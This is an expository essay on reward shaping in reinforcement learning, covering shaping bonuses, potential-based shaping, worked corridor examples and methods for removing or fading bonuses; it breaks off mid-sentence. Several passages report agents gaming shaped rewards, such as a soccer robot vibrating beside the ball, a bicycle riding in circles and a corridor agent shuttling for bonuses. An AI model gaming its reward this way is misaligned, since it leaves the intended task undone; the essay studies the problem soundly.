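# Whether reward-shaping bonuses can be removed after an initial search without losing learned behaviour

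## Sparse rewards, shaping bonuses and what it means to remove them

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In some tasks, rewards are so rare that the program may never find one. The designer can then add smaller rewards, called shaping bonuses, for signs of progress, such as moving closer to a goal or entering a part of a maze for the first time. These bonuses give the program something to learn from early on, but a program that maximises its total reward will sometimes collect them and leave the task undone.

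One response is to use the bonuses only for the initial search. Once the program has found some successes, the designer removes the bonuses and continues training with the task's own reward. Whether the program keeps its successful behaviour after that is partly a mathematical question and partly a question of how learning algorithms behave in practice.

### States, returns and rewards

The learning program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. At each time step the environment is in some state, such as the positions of the pieces on a board. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and a trajectory is the record of the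 states and actions along the way.

A good policy does not simply chase the next reward. It maximises the return, which is the sum of the rewards over the episode with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The value function gives the return an agent can expect from each state if it follows a given policy. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, illustrates γ with a row of five states and a reward of 1 at one end. With γ at 0, only the last step before the goal has any value, so the values give an agent farther back no guidance. With γ at 1, a detour is worth as much as the direct route. At 0.9, the shortest path has the highest value, which is normally what the designer wants.

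A learning algorithm improves a policy by making actions that led to higher returns more likely, which only works if returns differ. Murphy defines sparse reward as reward that is zero for almost all states and actions. Suppose that a task takes 40 correct left-or-right choices in a row, and that any mistake sends the agent back to the start. An agent that chooses at random will need about two trillion steps, on average, to finish once. Until then every return is zero, so the algorithm has no basis for favouring correct choices over mistakes.

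Shaping adds reward where the task reward is zero. The designer replaces the reward r with r + F, where r is the task reward, which measures what the designer wants, and F is the shaping bonus. F may reflect a guess about which states are good. It may also be an exploration bonus, which is large for actions the agent has rarely tried and shrinks as they become familiar. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes training on the sum while judging performance on the task reward alone. This mismatch causes the trouble, but it also makes removal possible, since the task reward remains when F goes to zero. If the designer had replaced the task reward instead of adding to it, removing the replacement would leave nothing to train on.

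The technique has a record of success. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) cites its use in state-of-the-art play of the video game Dota 2. The paper also lists failures, including a soccer robot that earned a bonus for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

### From animal training to bicycles

The name and idea of shaping come from psychology. Bahrpeyma traces the method through work on training physical robots back to B. F. Skinner's 1938 work on operant conditioning, the study of how rewards change what animals do. Animal trainers also face sparse rewards, because a rat that has never pressed a lever has never earned food for pressing it. The trainer therefore uses successive approximation, giving food first for turning towards the lever, then only for approaching it, then only for touching it, and finally only for pressing it.

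In this procedure, the trainer stops rewarding each approximation once the animal has got past it. By the end, the rat gets no food for walking up to the lever, but it still does so because it has to reach the lever to press it. If the food for pressing stops as well, the behaviour declines, which psychologists call extinction. A behaviour therefore survives the removal of its bonus only if a later reward still maintains it. In reinforcement learning, the bonus often stays in place throughout training, so researchers need not ask what would maintain the behaviour without it.

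Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, borrowed shaping from behavioural psychology to train an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. They reported that the agent then drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

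A bicycle riding in a circle heads towards a distant goal for about half of each lap and away from it for the other half. The agent was rewarded for heading towards the goal and not penalised for heading away, so it gained reward on every lap. Circles of the right size are also physically very stable on a bicycle, which presumably helped an agent that was still learning not to fall over.

Some later accounts misreport where the bicycle went, which was in circles around its starting point. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, say it circled the goal, and *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* also places it near the goal. The error is harmless for most purposes, but it matters when considering whether the bonus can be removed. An agent circling the goal needs only a small change of course to reach it, while an agent circling its starting point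 may never have reached the goal at all.

Klassen reduces the case to a short line of states with a goal at the end. Each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100, with no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction, one step forward and one step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1. An agent that goes back and forth forever therefore collects unlimited reward, more than any finite reward at the goal. Discounting limits the value of an endless loop, so a small enough bonus does no harm, and in a simple enough environment one can calculate how small it must be.

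### A corridor with a threshold

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4 from left to right. It starts in cell 0 and steps left or right; a step left from cell 0 leaves it where it is. Entering cell 4 gives a task reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Without any bonus, the best policy is always to step right. The reward arrives on the fourth step, so the return from cell 0 is 0.9³ = 0.729. From cells 1, 2 and 3 it is 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

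Now let every step right pay a bonus b, including the step into cell 4, while steps left pay nothing. The choice that matters comes in cell 3. Stepping into cell 4 earns 1 + b and ends the episode. Turning back earns nothing at first, then b for the step from cell 2 to cell 3, then nothing again, and so on for ever:

0.9b + 0.9³b + 0.9⁵b + … = 0.9b / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74b

Shuttling between cells 2 and 3 gives a higher return than finishing when 4.74b is larger than 1 + b, which means b is above about 0.27.

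| Bonus b | Finish from cell 3 | Shuttle from cell 3 | Better policy with the bonus | Its task return from cell 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | finish | 0.729 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.47 | finish | 0.729 |
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.95 | finish | 0.729 |
| 0.3 | 1.30 | 1.42 | shuttle | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.37 | shuttle | 0 |

The change at the threshold is abrupt. At 0.2 the bonus costs nothing in task performance, and at 0.3 it costs everything, although a single bonus is still less than a third of the reward for finishing. A longer corridor has the same threshold, because the decision always falls in the last cell before the end. A more patient agent has a lower one. For a general γ the threshold is (1 − γ²)/(γ² + γ − 1), which at γ = 0.99 comes to about 0.02. (Below a γ of about 0.62 no bonus of any size makes shuttling worthwhile, but an agent that short-sighted is of little use on long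 tasks.)

Keeping the bonus small would be enough in the corridor. In other environments, the designer would have to know how much every loop is worth compared with success, and if the designer knew that, there would be little left for the agent to learn. Marklund and colleagues show that a bonus can do harm even when it is too small for anyone to think of checking it. In their example, an intermediate state that serves only as a means has a task reward of −1, and a goal state beyond it has a large reward M. After reaching the goal, the agent has to spend a long time in a third state where nothing happens. If the designer's reward gives M/20 in the intermediate state, the agent can collect M/20 at every step by staying there, or M once in a long while by going to the goal. When the wait is long enough, the agent stays, and its average task reward is −1, the worst that any policy can achieve.

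Their theorem generalises the point to rewards that mix the true reward of each state with its value, meaning the reward to come. Even if the mixture is slight, the best policy under the mixed reward is the worst one under the true reward when M is large enough and the wait is long enough. Marklund and colleagues prove this only for their three-state example, but they expect trouble more widely when the agent cannot revisit the highly rewarding states often and can easily revisit some promising but unrewarding ones. The corridor has both features, since entering cell 4 ends the episode and cell 3 is always within reach. I would add that nearly any task in which success ends the episode has them too, and designers often use bonuses for such tasks.

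### The case for taking the bonus away

One solution is to give no bonus for progress. Marklund and colleagues quote Sutton and Barto's textbook, which advises against using the reward to tell the agent how to do the task, since the agent may achieve the subgoals without the real goal. This advice is sound when the agent can find the real goal unaided, but it doesn't help an agent facing two trillion steps. Another solution is potential-based shaping, from Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), which designs the bonus so that loops add no net reward. A third is to remove the bonus after the initial search, which requires the least of the bonus itself.

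1. (Discovery) The bonus leads the search to successful trajectories, ones that earn the task reward.
2. (Ranking) Once the bonus is gone, the task reward alone makes those trajectories better than anything else the agent has found.
3. (Retention) Further training without the bonus keeps the successful behaviour.

If all of this holds, the bonus can be crude, because it only has to produce some successes before it is removed. It doesn't have to leave the best policy unchanged or stay below any threshold. Bahrpeyma organises the theory of shaping around two questions: whether a solution to the problem with the bonus also solves the original problem, and whether the bonus makes the problem easier. Removing the bonus relaxes the first requirement, since a policy that is wrong for the original task can still be a good starting point for learning it.

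The corridor shows how this is supposed to work. An agent trained with b = 0.5 learns to shuttle between cells 2 and 3. Because it passes through cell 3 on every second step and still takes occasional random actions while learning, it eventually steps into cell 4 and earns the task reward. Discovery therefore holds, even though the bonus has made shuttling the better policy. When b is then set to zero, shuttling is worth 0 and finishing from cell 3 is worth 1, so Ranking holds as well.

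Retention is less certain, because the agent keeps what it has learned when the bonus stops. If it stores an estimated return for each action, its estimates in cell 3 at that moment are about 2.37 for turning back and 1.5 for finishing. The correct figures without the bonus are 0.81 and 1, since turning back only delays finishing by two steps. The agent will not change course until further training brings the first estimate below the second. This will happen with five cells and a separate entry for each action, but it is not guaranteed in a neural network, where an adjustment for one state alters the behaviour in others.

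Each premise can fail without the others. The circling bicycle is plausibly a failure of Discovery. If the agent never got near the goal, removing the bonus would have left it with no reward to learn from. Ranking fails when the task reward is itself wrong and is higher for some shortcut than for the intended behaviour, which removing the bonus does not fix. A theorem about optimal policies helps least with Retention, because Retention concerns how a particular algorithm moves from one policy to another.

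A designer who worries about Retention could stop training once the bonus is no longer needed and keep the policy as it is. This is safe for the agent with b = 0.1, which already walks straight to cell 4, but the agent with b = 0.5 would keep shuttling. Useful removal therefore means both reducing the bonus to zero, at once or gradually, and training further on the task reward. The further training corrects whatever the bonus distorted, but it also puts the good behaviour at risk.

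### Two ways to lose behaviour

Behaviour will change when a bonus ends, and not every change is a failure. If removal works, the agent with b = 0.5 stops shuttling, which now earns no reward, and its task return rises from 0 to 0.729. Removal is meant to produce this change, but a designer who measured success by how much of the old behaviour survived would count it as damage.

In the other case, an agent that had learned to walk to cell 4 stops doing so after the bonus ends, although entering cell 4 still gives a reward of 1. The agent has forgotten rewarded behaviour, and its task return falls because of a fault in the learning, not the reward.

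A behaviour has lost its reward only if it neither earns the task reward nor leads to it. Once b is zero, the step from cell 0 to cell 1 earns no immediate reward, but it is still worth taking because it moves the agent from a state worth 0.729 to one worth 0.81. Likewise, a bicycle agent that had a bonus for staying upright should keep balancing without it, as long as reaching the goal still earns a reward and the agent can't get there lying on its side. The practical test is to compare the task return before and after removing the bonus. If the return holds steady or rises, the agent didn't need whatever behaviour it dropped for the task as the reward defines it.

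Suppose the bonus had also rewarded smooth riding, which the designer wanted but never wrote into the task reward. After the designer removes the bonus, the agent may ride roughly to the goal and score exactly as well as before. Task return would not show the loss of smooth riding, and more training on the same task reward would not restore it.

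## Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

A bonus that never changes which policy is best does not have to be removed. Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of bonus with this property in 1999. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is a guess at how promising the state is. A step from s to the next state s′ then earns

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's own discount factor. Moving somewhere more promising usually earns a bonus, and moving back usually costs one. With a potential based on distance, the bicycle agent of Randløv and Alstrøm would have had to give back on one half of each circle roughly what it earned on the other.

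### Why the bonuses cancel

Suppose an agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, up to s_N. The discounted sum of its bonuses is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and this continues down the line. What remains is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded, γᴺΦ(s_N) goes to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot influence because it does not choose where it starts. The bonus therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best and the ranking of the others does not change. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed for a journey depends only on where it starts and ends.

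In the five-cell corridor, let Φ be 0.1 times the cell number, except at the goal, cell 4, where it is zero. Steps right from cells 0, 1 and 2 earn bonuses of 0.09, 0.08 and 0.07. The step into cell 4 then earns a bonus of −0.3, which cancels the earlier three when all four are discounted to the start.

Shuttling now loses reward, because going from cell 2 to cell 3 and back earns 0.07 − 0.9 × 0.12 = −0.038. From cell 3, finishing is worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and shuttling forever is worth −0.3. The difference is 1, the same as without a bonus. It would still be 1 if the designer multiplied every potential by a thousand, so the potentials don't have to stay below any threshold.

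### When only this form will do

The 1999 paper also proves a limited converse. If the designer knows nothing about which actions lead to which states, only a potential-based bonus is guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged, however the environment works and whatever the task reward is.

Designers usually know more than that. In a grid maze, they may not know where the walls are, but they know that the agent cannot jump across the map. Jenner and colleagues proved that the converse still holds when designers have this kind of partial knowledge. They assume only that, where a state has two possible successors, the agent might have a separate action leading to each.

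A bonus that is not potential-based can still be harmless in a particular task. For example, a flat bonus of 0.2 for each step right is not potential-based, since an agent moving back and forth gains from it on every lap, but it leaves the best policy in the corridor unchanged. The converse implies only that the same bonus would mislead an agent in some other environment or with some other task reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in one given task. A designer would need to know a good deal about the task already to make use of that wider set.

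### A bonus as a starting guess

An agent can keep a table of estimated returns, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. The correct value for taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards is Q*(s, a). In Q-learning, a standard algorithm for finding these values, the agent takes a step, receives a reward r, and moves Q(s, a) some fraction α of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state, s′.

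Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such agents. The bonus agent receives F at every step. The head-start agent never receives a bonus, but its estimates in each state begin higher by Φ(s). Given the same experiences, both agents change their tables by the same amount at every step. The head-start agent's error at a step is

r + γ[max Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

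where Q stands for the bonus agent's table. Collecting the potentials turns this into r + F + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), which is the bonus agent's error. The two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, agents that choose by comparing actions will behave identically. This covers always taking the highest-valued action, and it covers the usual ways of adding some randomness.

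A fixed potential is therefore equivalent to a set of initial guesses, which experience gradually overwrites. This is why it can't change the best policy, although a badly chosen potential may not help the agent and can even make that policy too slow to learn in practice. Wiewiora points out that if the estimates start too low, the agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions just to find a goal. If they start too high, the agent needs only polynomial time in deterministic environments.

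The proof applies to tables of estimates and to fixed potentials. With a table, Wiewiora advises designers to set the initial values directly instead of using the bonus. This is harder with a neural network, where the bonus is often a more convenient way to supply those values.

### Switching the bonus off anyway

The bonuses from any state s onwards sum to −Φ(s), so a fully trained agent has learned Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) instead of Q*(s, a). When the designer stops the bonus, these estimates are wrong for the new reward, but they still rank the actions correctly.

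The next updates, made without the bonus, disturb the stored estimates. The stored estimate for an action is Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), but its new target is r + γ[V*(s′) − Φ(s′)], where V*(s′) is the value of the best action in s′. This target equals Q*(s, a) − γΦ(s′), so the first update changes the estimate by −F, or by −αF if the agent moves only a fraction α of the way to the target. The update therefore lowers the estimates for actions that the bonus encouraged and raises them for actions that it discouraged.

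Suppose that the corridor agent has learned perfectly, and that after removal it updates all eight estimates at once with α = 1.

| Cell | Right, at removal | Left, at removal | Right, after one update | Left, after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.639 | 0.656 |
| 1 | 0.710 | 0.556 | 0.630 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.529 | 0.630 | 0.639 |
| 3 | 0.700 | 0.510 | 1.000 | 0.630 |

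After one round, the agent's estimates favour going left in cells 0, 1 and 2. If it started in cell 0 and followed them, it would push against the wall for ever, and its task return would fall from 0.729 to 0. Stepping right has the highest estimate in every cell again only after the fourth round.

Slower learning reduces the harm from removing the bonus. Suppose the agent updates only the actions it takes, with α = 0.1 and no random exploration. It walks straight to cell 4 for another ten episodes after the removal, so a designer who checked performance then would see nothing wrong. In the eleventh episode it starts by stepping into the wall, and it wastes a handful of steps this way before its estimates recover.

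Adding Φ(s) to every estimate at the moment of removal prevents all of this. In cell 2, the values 0.700 and 0.529 become 0.900 and 0.729, which are correct for the task reward alone, so further updates don't change them. The addition turns Wiewiora's bonus agent into the head-start agent. It therefore works at any point in training and keeps the designer's guess in states the agent hasn't visited, where plain removal would lose it. With a neural network, the designer can leave the weights unchanged and add Φ(s) to the output from then on, as long as Φ can still be computed.

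There is little reason to remove a bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged. A designer might still want to if they doubt that the bonus meets the theorem's conditions.

### Where episodes end

The proof eliminated the term γᴺΦ(s_N) by assuming that the episode never ends. Most training episodes do end, and the agent has some control over which state they end in. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. The first has no task reward and a potential of 1000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the agent compares 1000γ with 100 + 10γ, so it prefers the end state with no task reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

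The solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state ends the episode. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the last bonus to zero, but this does not work because the same imbalance can arise one step before the end. The corridor example uses zero potential at the end, so the agent receives a bonus of −0.3 on entering cell 4.

The rule also applies when a time limit ends the episode. If time runs out while the agent is in cell 3, the potential there counts as zero for that step, although it is 0.3 whenever the agent passes through. Otherwise, the program rewards the agent for being in a promising cell when the episode ends.

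### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potential as training goes on, or to let a program learn it. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee still holds if the bonus uses each state's potential at the time of the visit:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

When the agent leaves a state, it loses the same potential that it gained on arriving, so the terms still cancel however Φ changes in between. Φ need not converge, as Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated with random potentials that never did. But shaping is no longer equivalent to setting initial values, because values set before training cannot reflect later changes to Φ.

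Fading a potential to zero is one such change, so the theorem covers it. However, later shaping terms must still cancel any bonus the agent has received. If the designer cuts the bonus while the agent is in cell 3, the agent keeps the 0.27 it gained for getting there. Cutting the bonus between episodes avoids this, but the stored estimates will still be off by the old Φ(s) until the agent relearns them or the designer adds Φ(s) back.

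### Converting arbitrary advice

Many useful bonuses, such as a reward for every step to the right, are not differences of potentials. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method meant to turn any such bonus into a potential. The agent learns a second table, Φ(s, a), which estimates the return it would get if its only reward were the bonus with the sign reversed. Once this table is accurate, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the original bonus on average. They argued that the best policy would not change if the table started at zero.

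This seems suspect because, if the converted bonus reproduces the advice, the agent in effect maximises the task reward plus the advice, which is the problem the method was supposed to solve. In the corridor, advice worth 0.5 for each step right would become a bonus of the same size, and the agent would shuttle back and forth.

In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues found the error in the proof. The learned values are too low by the current Φ(s, a), but the proof used its initial value of zero. Because this potential depends on the action, it can change which action looks best, so the agent must add it back before choosing.

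Behboudian and colleagues tested this in a two-by-two grid, with bad advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. The published method never reached the best policy, even when the agent began by choosing at random half the time. The corrected version did, but with good advice it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Good advice makes Φ negative, and by the time the agent adds Φ back, it is more negative than the values used in the earlier bonuses. The correction then pushes the agent away from the actions the adviser recommended. Behboudian and colleagues abandoned the conversion and proposed fading the advice out on a schedule instead.

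### Converting exploration bonuses

Exploration bonuses are harder still, since they depend on everything the agent has seen so far. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, handle them by taking the money back. Their method, PBIM, pays the exploration bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, and then subtracts everything the agent has received, adjusted for discounting. Suppose that the bonus is 0.1 on each of the first three steps of a four-step episode, with γ = 0.9. The charge on the fourth step is

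0.1/0.9³ + 0.1/0.9² + 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.372

Discounted to the start, the charge is worth 0.271, exactly what the three bonuses were worth.

The proof requires that the bonus at each step not depend on the agent's later actions. Most exploration bonuses meet this condition. The main exception is empowerment, which rewards the agent for reaching states where its future actions could have more influence. In two small test environments, a grid with a locked door and a walk along a cliff edge, PBIM kept the agent from settling on a worse policy, and in some cases it sped up training.

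An agent that understood this arrangement would ignore the bonus, since it can never keep any of it. The method relies on the agent being slow to learn this. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, the longer paper by the same group, presents the long delay before the bonus is taken back as an advantage. But because of the delay, the agent may at first learn that early states are good and late ones bad, which is the reverse of what exploration needs. A second version of PBIM therefore subtracts the average bonus at each step, so that the amount taken back at the end is zero on average.

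Long episodes can also make the penalty that cancels a bonus very large. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, cancelling a bonus from the first step takes a penalty about 23,000 times its size, so a bonus of 0.01 leads to a penalty of roughly 230. The two still cancel after discounting, but few neural networks will learn well from a reward like that.

Generalised Reward Matching, or GRM, lets the designer choose when repayment happens. A matching function m(t, i) gives the share of the bonus from step i that the agent repays at step t:

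F′ₜ = Fₜ − Σ γ^(i−t) Fᵢ m(t, i), summed over i from 0 to t

The shares subtracted for each bonus must add up to 1, and none can be subtracted before the agent receives the bonus. Subtracting the whole bonus immediately cancels it, and subtracting it all at the end of the episode gives PBIM. With a delay of ten steps and γ = 0.99, the amount subtracted is only about 11% larger than the original bonus. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* proves that every potential-based bonus that preserves the best policies can be written in this form.

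### Shifted and bootstrapped potentials

Two studies from 2025 looked at what makes a potential effective for neural networks, and both began with small tabular problems. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, start by observing that a reward's effect depends on the agent's existing estimates. If every estimate begins at Q₀, the first try at an action raises its estimate only when the reward, including the bonus, is more than (1 − γ)Q₀. In the corridor with Q₀ = 1, this threshold is 0.1. The steps right earn 0.09, 0.08 and 0.07, so the first try at each one lowers its estimate.

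Their remedy is to add a constant b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state. This raises the bonus for each step between non-terminal states by b. In the corridor, setting b = 0.1 lowers those potentials by 1 and raises the bonuses for steps right to 0.19, 0.18 and 0.17, while the bonuses for steps left stay at zero or below.

They tested this in a grid world with a potential that described the route to the goal perfectly. When the only task reward was 1 at the goal, the agent learned the best policy within 250,000 steps only if b matched the initial estimates. With the wrong b, its performance did not improve.

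When each step gave a reward of −1 instead, even the right b worked only some of the time. With γ at 0.95, the shift lowers the potentials by about 20, so the agent gets a bonus of about 20 whenever an episode ends, even if it ends by running out of time. In some runs the agent learned quickly, and in others it got stuck returning to wherever a previous episode had been cut off.

The results with neural networks depended on the task. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, zero or negative values of b worked better than training without a bonus, while positive values left performance close to zero. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the agent solved the task reliably only when b was 0 or 1, and 1 worked better.

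Müller and Kudenko also discuss an older finding that small improvements in potential can earn a negative bonus. If the corridor had 20 cells and Φ were still 0.1 times the cell number, the step from cell 10 to cell 11 would earn 0.9 × 1.1 − 1.0 = −0.01, and every later step forward would also earn a negative bonus.

Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, do without a designer's guess. At each point in training, their potential is η times the agent's own current estimate of the state's value, where η is a constant. They prove that learning converges for η between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The potential then settles at η/(1 + η) times the true value. (The theorem as printed has 1/(1 + η), but the proof gives η/(1 + η).)

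They trained agents on 40 Atari video games, with five runs for each setting. The median score rose from 45% to 60% of human level. Performance improved by more than 10% in 21 games and got worse in six. These counts somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because they use the best of six non-zero values of η for each game.

The best value overall was about 2. With γ at 0.99, the convergence proof covers only values up to 0.005, so the best value was about 400 times the largest for which anyone has shown that the method converges. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from shaping, because Adamczyk and colleagues show that, for a simpler learning rule, their bonus is equivalent to dividing the reward by 1 + η and multiplying the learning rate by the same factor.

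### The same optimum, a different agent

The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but not that an agent will find it. In Müller and Kudenko's grid world, the best policy was the same in every run, but under most settings of b the agent never found it. The theorem guarantees even less about what agents will learn when several learn together. Devlin and Kudenko note that potential-based bonuses preserve the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. The bonuses can still change which equilibrium the group reaches.

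Ordinary engineering can also break the cancellation. Bahrpeyma lists replay buffers and reward normalisation among the parts of current systems that put the guarantees in question. A replay buffer stores past steps so the agent can learn from them again. If it stores the reward with the bonus already added, the agent will keep learning from the bonus after the designer removes it. Normalisation rescales rewards, and a crude version clips them to −1, 0 or 1. In the corridor, clipping would turn the 0.07 for stepping from cell 2 to cell 3 into 1, and the −0.12 for stepping back into −1. The shuttle would then earn 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 per lap after discounting.

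A bonus with a correct potential satisfies the Ranking premise, because policies rank the same with and without it. It may also help with Discovery if the guess behind the potential is good. The 2025 experiments did not test Retention, because the bonus stayed on throughout training. If the value estimates are stored in a table, adding Φ(s) back to them makes removal harmless. In a neural network, this corrects the estimates only at the moment of removal, and the risk from further training remains.

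## Bonuses that are reduced on a schedule or switched off at a threshold

Most hand-written bonuses are not differences of potentials, and they change the best policy if they are large enough. A designer who uses one has to remove it eventually, and the rule for when can depend on how long training has run, how well the agent performs the task, or how familiar it is with its surroundings.

### Three rules for removal

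The simplest method is to reduce the bonus on a schedule fixed in advance, such as linearly to zero over the first million steps. Researchers also use schedules to fade out rewards for imitating a demonstration. A schedule ensures that the agent eventually trains on the task reward alone. But if it is too short, the bonus disappears before the agent has succeeded at the task, and if it is too long, the agent has more time to settle into whatever behaviour the bonus rewards.

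Even a potential-based bonus can lose its guarantee if the designer simply multiplies it by a falling weight, as Bahrpeyma notes, unless the weight changes only between episodes.

Under a performance rule, the training program measures the task reward and removes the bonus when the score passes a threshold or stops improving. This avoids removing the bonus too early, but the program may never remove it at all. In the corridor with b = 0.5, an agent that has learned to shuttle will sometimes step into the goal at random, but usually so late that its discounted task return stays close to zero. It will never reach a threshold of half the maximum. A threshold works only if the agent passes it before it has learned to exploit the bonus. (Constrained methods use task performance differently, to limit the bonus throughout training.)

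Exploration bonuses shrink by themselves as states become familiar. Some depend on how often the agent has visited a state, and others on a neural network's error in predicting what the agent will see, which falls with practice. Suppose the bonus in the corridor is 0.5/√n for the nth step right from each cell. It drops below the threshold of 0.27 on the fourth such step and reaches 0.05 by the hundredth. The bonus shrinks whether or not the agent has found the goal, so the agent may use it up before getting there. A decayed exploration bonus failed on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very sparse rewards.

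Bahrpeyma sorts adaptive bonuses by these three triggers, among others. In a comparison of 21 methods, six that adapt to the agent's experience are proven to preserve the best policies exactly, but none that adapt to measured performance are. Such a proof matters less if the bonus falls to zero, because the agent then trains on the task reward whichever rule removed the bonus. None of the rules guarantees that the agent will have a good policy by then.

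### A linear schedule in the corridor

If b falls linearly from 0.5 to 0, slowly enough that it barely changes within an episode, the best policy switches from shuttling to finishing when b reaches the threshold of about 0.268. This happens 46% of the way through the schedule.

For the remaining 54% of the schedule, the bonus still rewards steps to the right but no longer makes shuttling worthwhile. This is a reason to fade a bonus instead of cutting it abruptly from 0.5 to 0, which skips the range where it helps without doing harm.

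The agent follows the change only if it has already entered the goal. Suppose its estimates start at zero and it stops taking random actions once it has learned to shuttle. If it has never stepped into cell 4, its estimate for that step is still zero. Its estimate for shuttling falls with b but stays above zero, so it keeps shuttling even after the schedule ends.

If the agent entered the goal once at the start, with a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate of the value of finishing is a tenth of 1.5, or 0.15. It switches when the value of shuttling drops below 0.15, about 94% of the way through. Only an agent that tries the last step often enough to keep its estimate accurate will switch at 46%.

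### Keeping advice out of the task estimates

The agent with b = 0.5 has trouble after removal because it stores one number per action, with the bonus and the task reward mixed together. Policy invariant explicit shaping, or PIES, keeps them apart. Behboudian and colleagues proposed it after they gave up on converting advice into potentials. It has four steps:

1. The agent learns estimates Q(s, a) from the task reward alone.
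2. It learns a second set, Φ(s, a), from the adviser's reward with the sign reversed, so −Φ estimates how much advice reward will follow an action.
3. It chooses the action with the highest Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).
4. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero.

Suppose that the advice in the corridor is worth 0.5 for each step right, and that the agent has learned to shuttle but has also entered the goal often enough to know what it is worth. Its estimates in cell 3 are then:

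| Action in cell 3 | Task estimate | Advice estimate | Total with ξ = 1 | Total with ξ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Turn back | 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 0 |

When ξ is 1, the PIES agent's totals match those of an agent that receives the advice as a bonus, and it shuttles back and forth in the same way. When ξ reaches zero, the PIES agent heads for the goal immediately, while the bonus agent still has to unlearn the value of 2.37.

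The advice still affects the task estimates somewhat. Behboudian and colleagues used Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates towards the value of the action the agent takes next. While the agent shuttles, its task estimate for turning back is therefore 0, the task return from shuttling, rather than the 0.81 it could get by turning round and finishing. These estimates become correct only after the agent starts behaving correctly.

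In the two-by-two grid, PIES found the best policy even with bad advice, and good advice made learning slightly faster. The gains were clearer in a 20-by-20 grid and in balancing a pole on a cart, where Behboudian and colleagues tested only good advice. Once ξ is zero, the agent is an ordinary Sarsa learner, so the usual convergence results apply however bad the advice was.

However, the experiments used values of C chosen to suit the advice. In the small grid, the best value was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good, so the bad advice was gone after about five episodes. A designer would not use advice they knew was bad, and if they didn't know, they would have to guess C. The experiments also used tables and simple linear estimators, so they don't show how well the separation works in a deep network.

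### Shortening the horizon and lengthening it again

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, change the discount factor along with the reward. They begin with a guess h(s) at the best return available from each state, which may come from domain knowledge, logged data or demonstrations. With a perfect guess, an agent could act well by looking one step ahead. Potential-based shaping doesn't exploit this, because it leaves the discount factor alone and the algorithm still tries to work out distant consequences. Cheng and colleagues instead train the agent with

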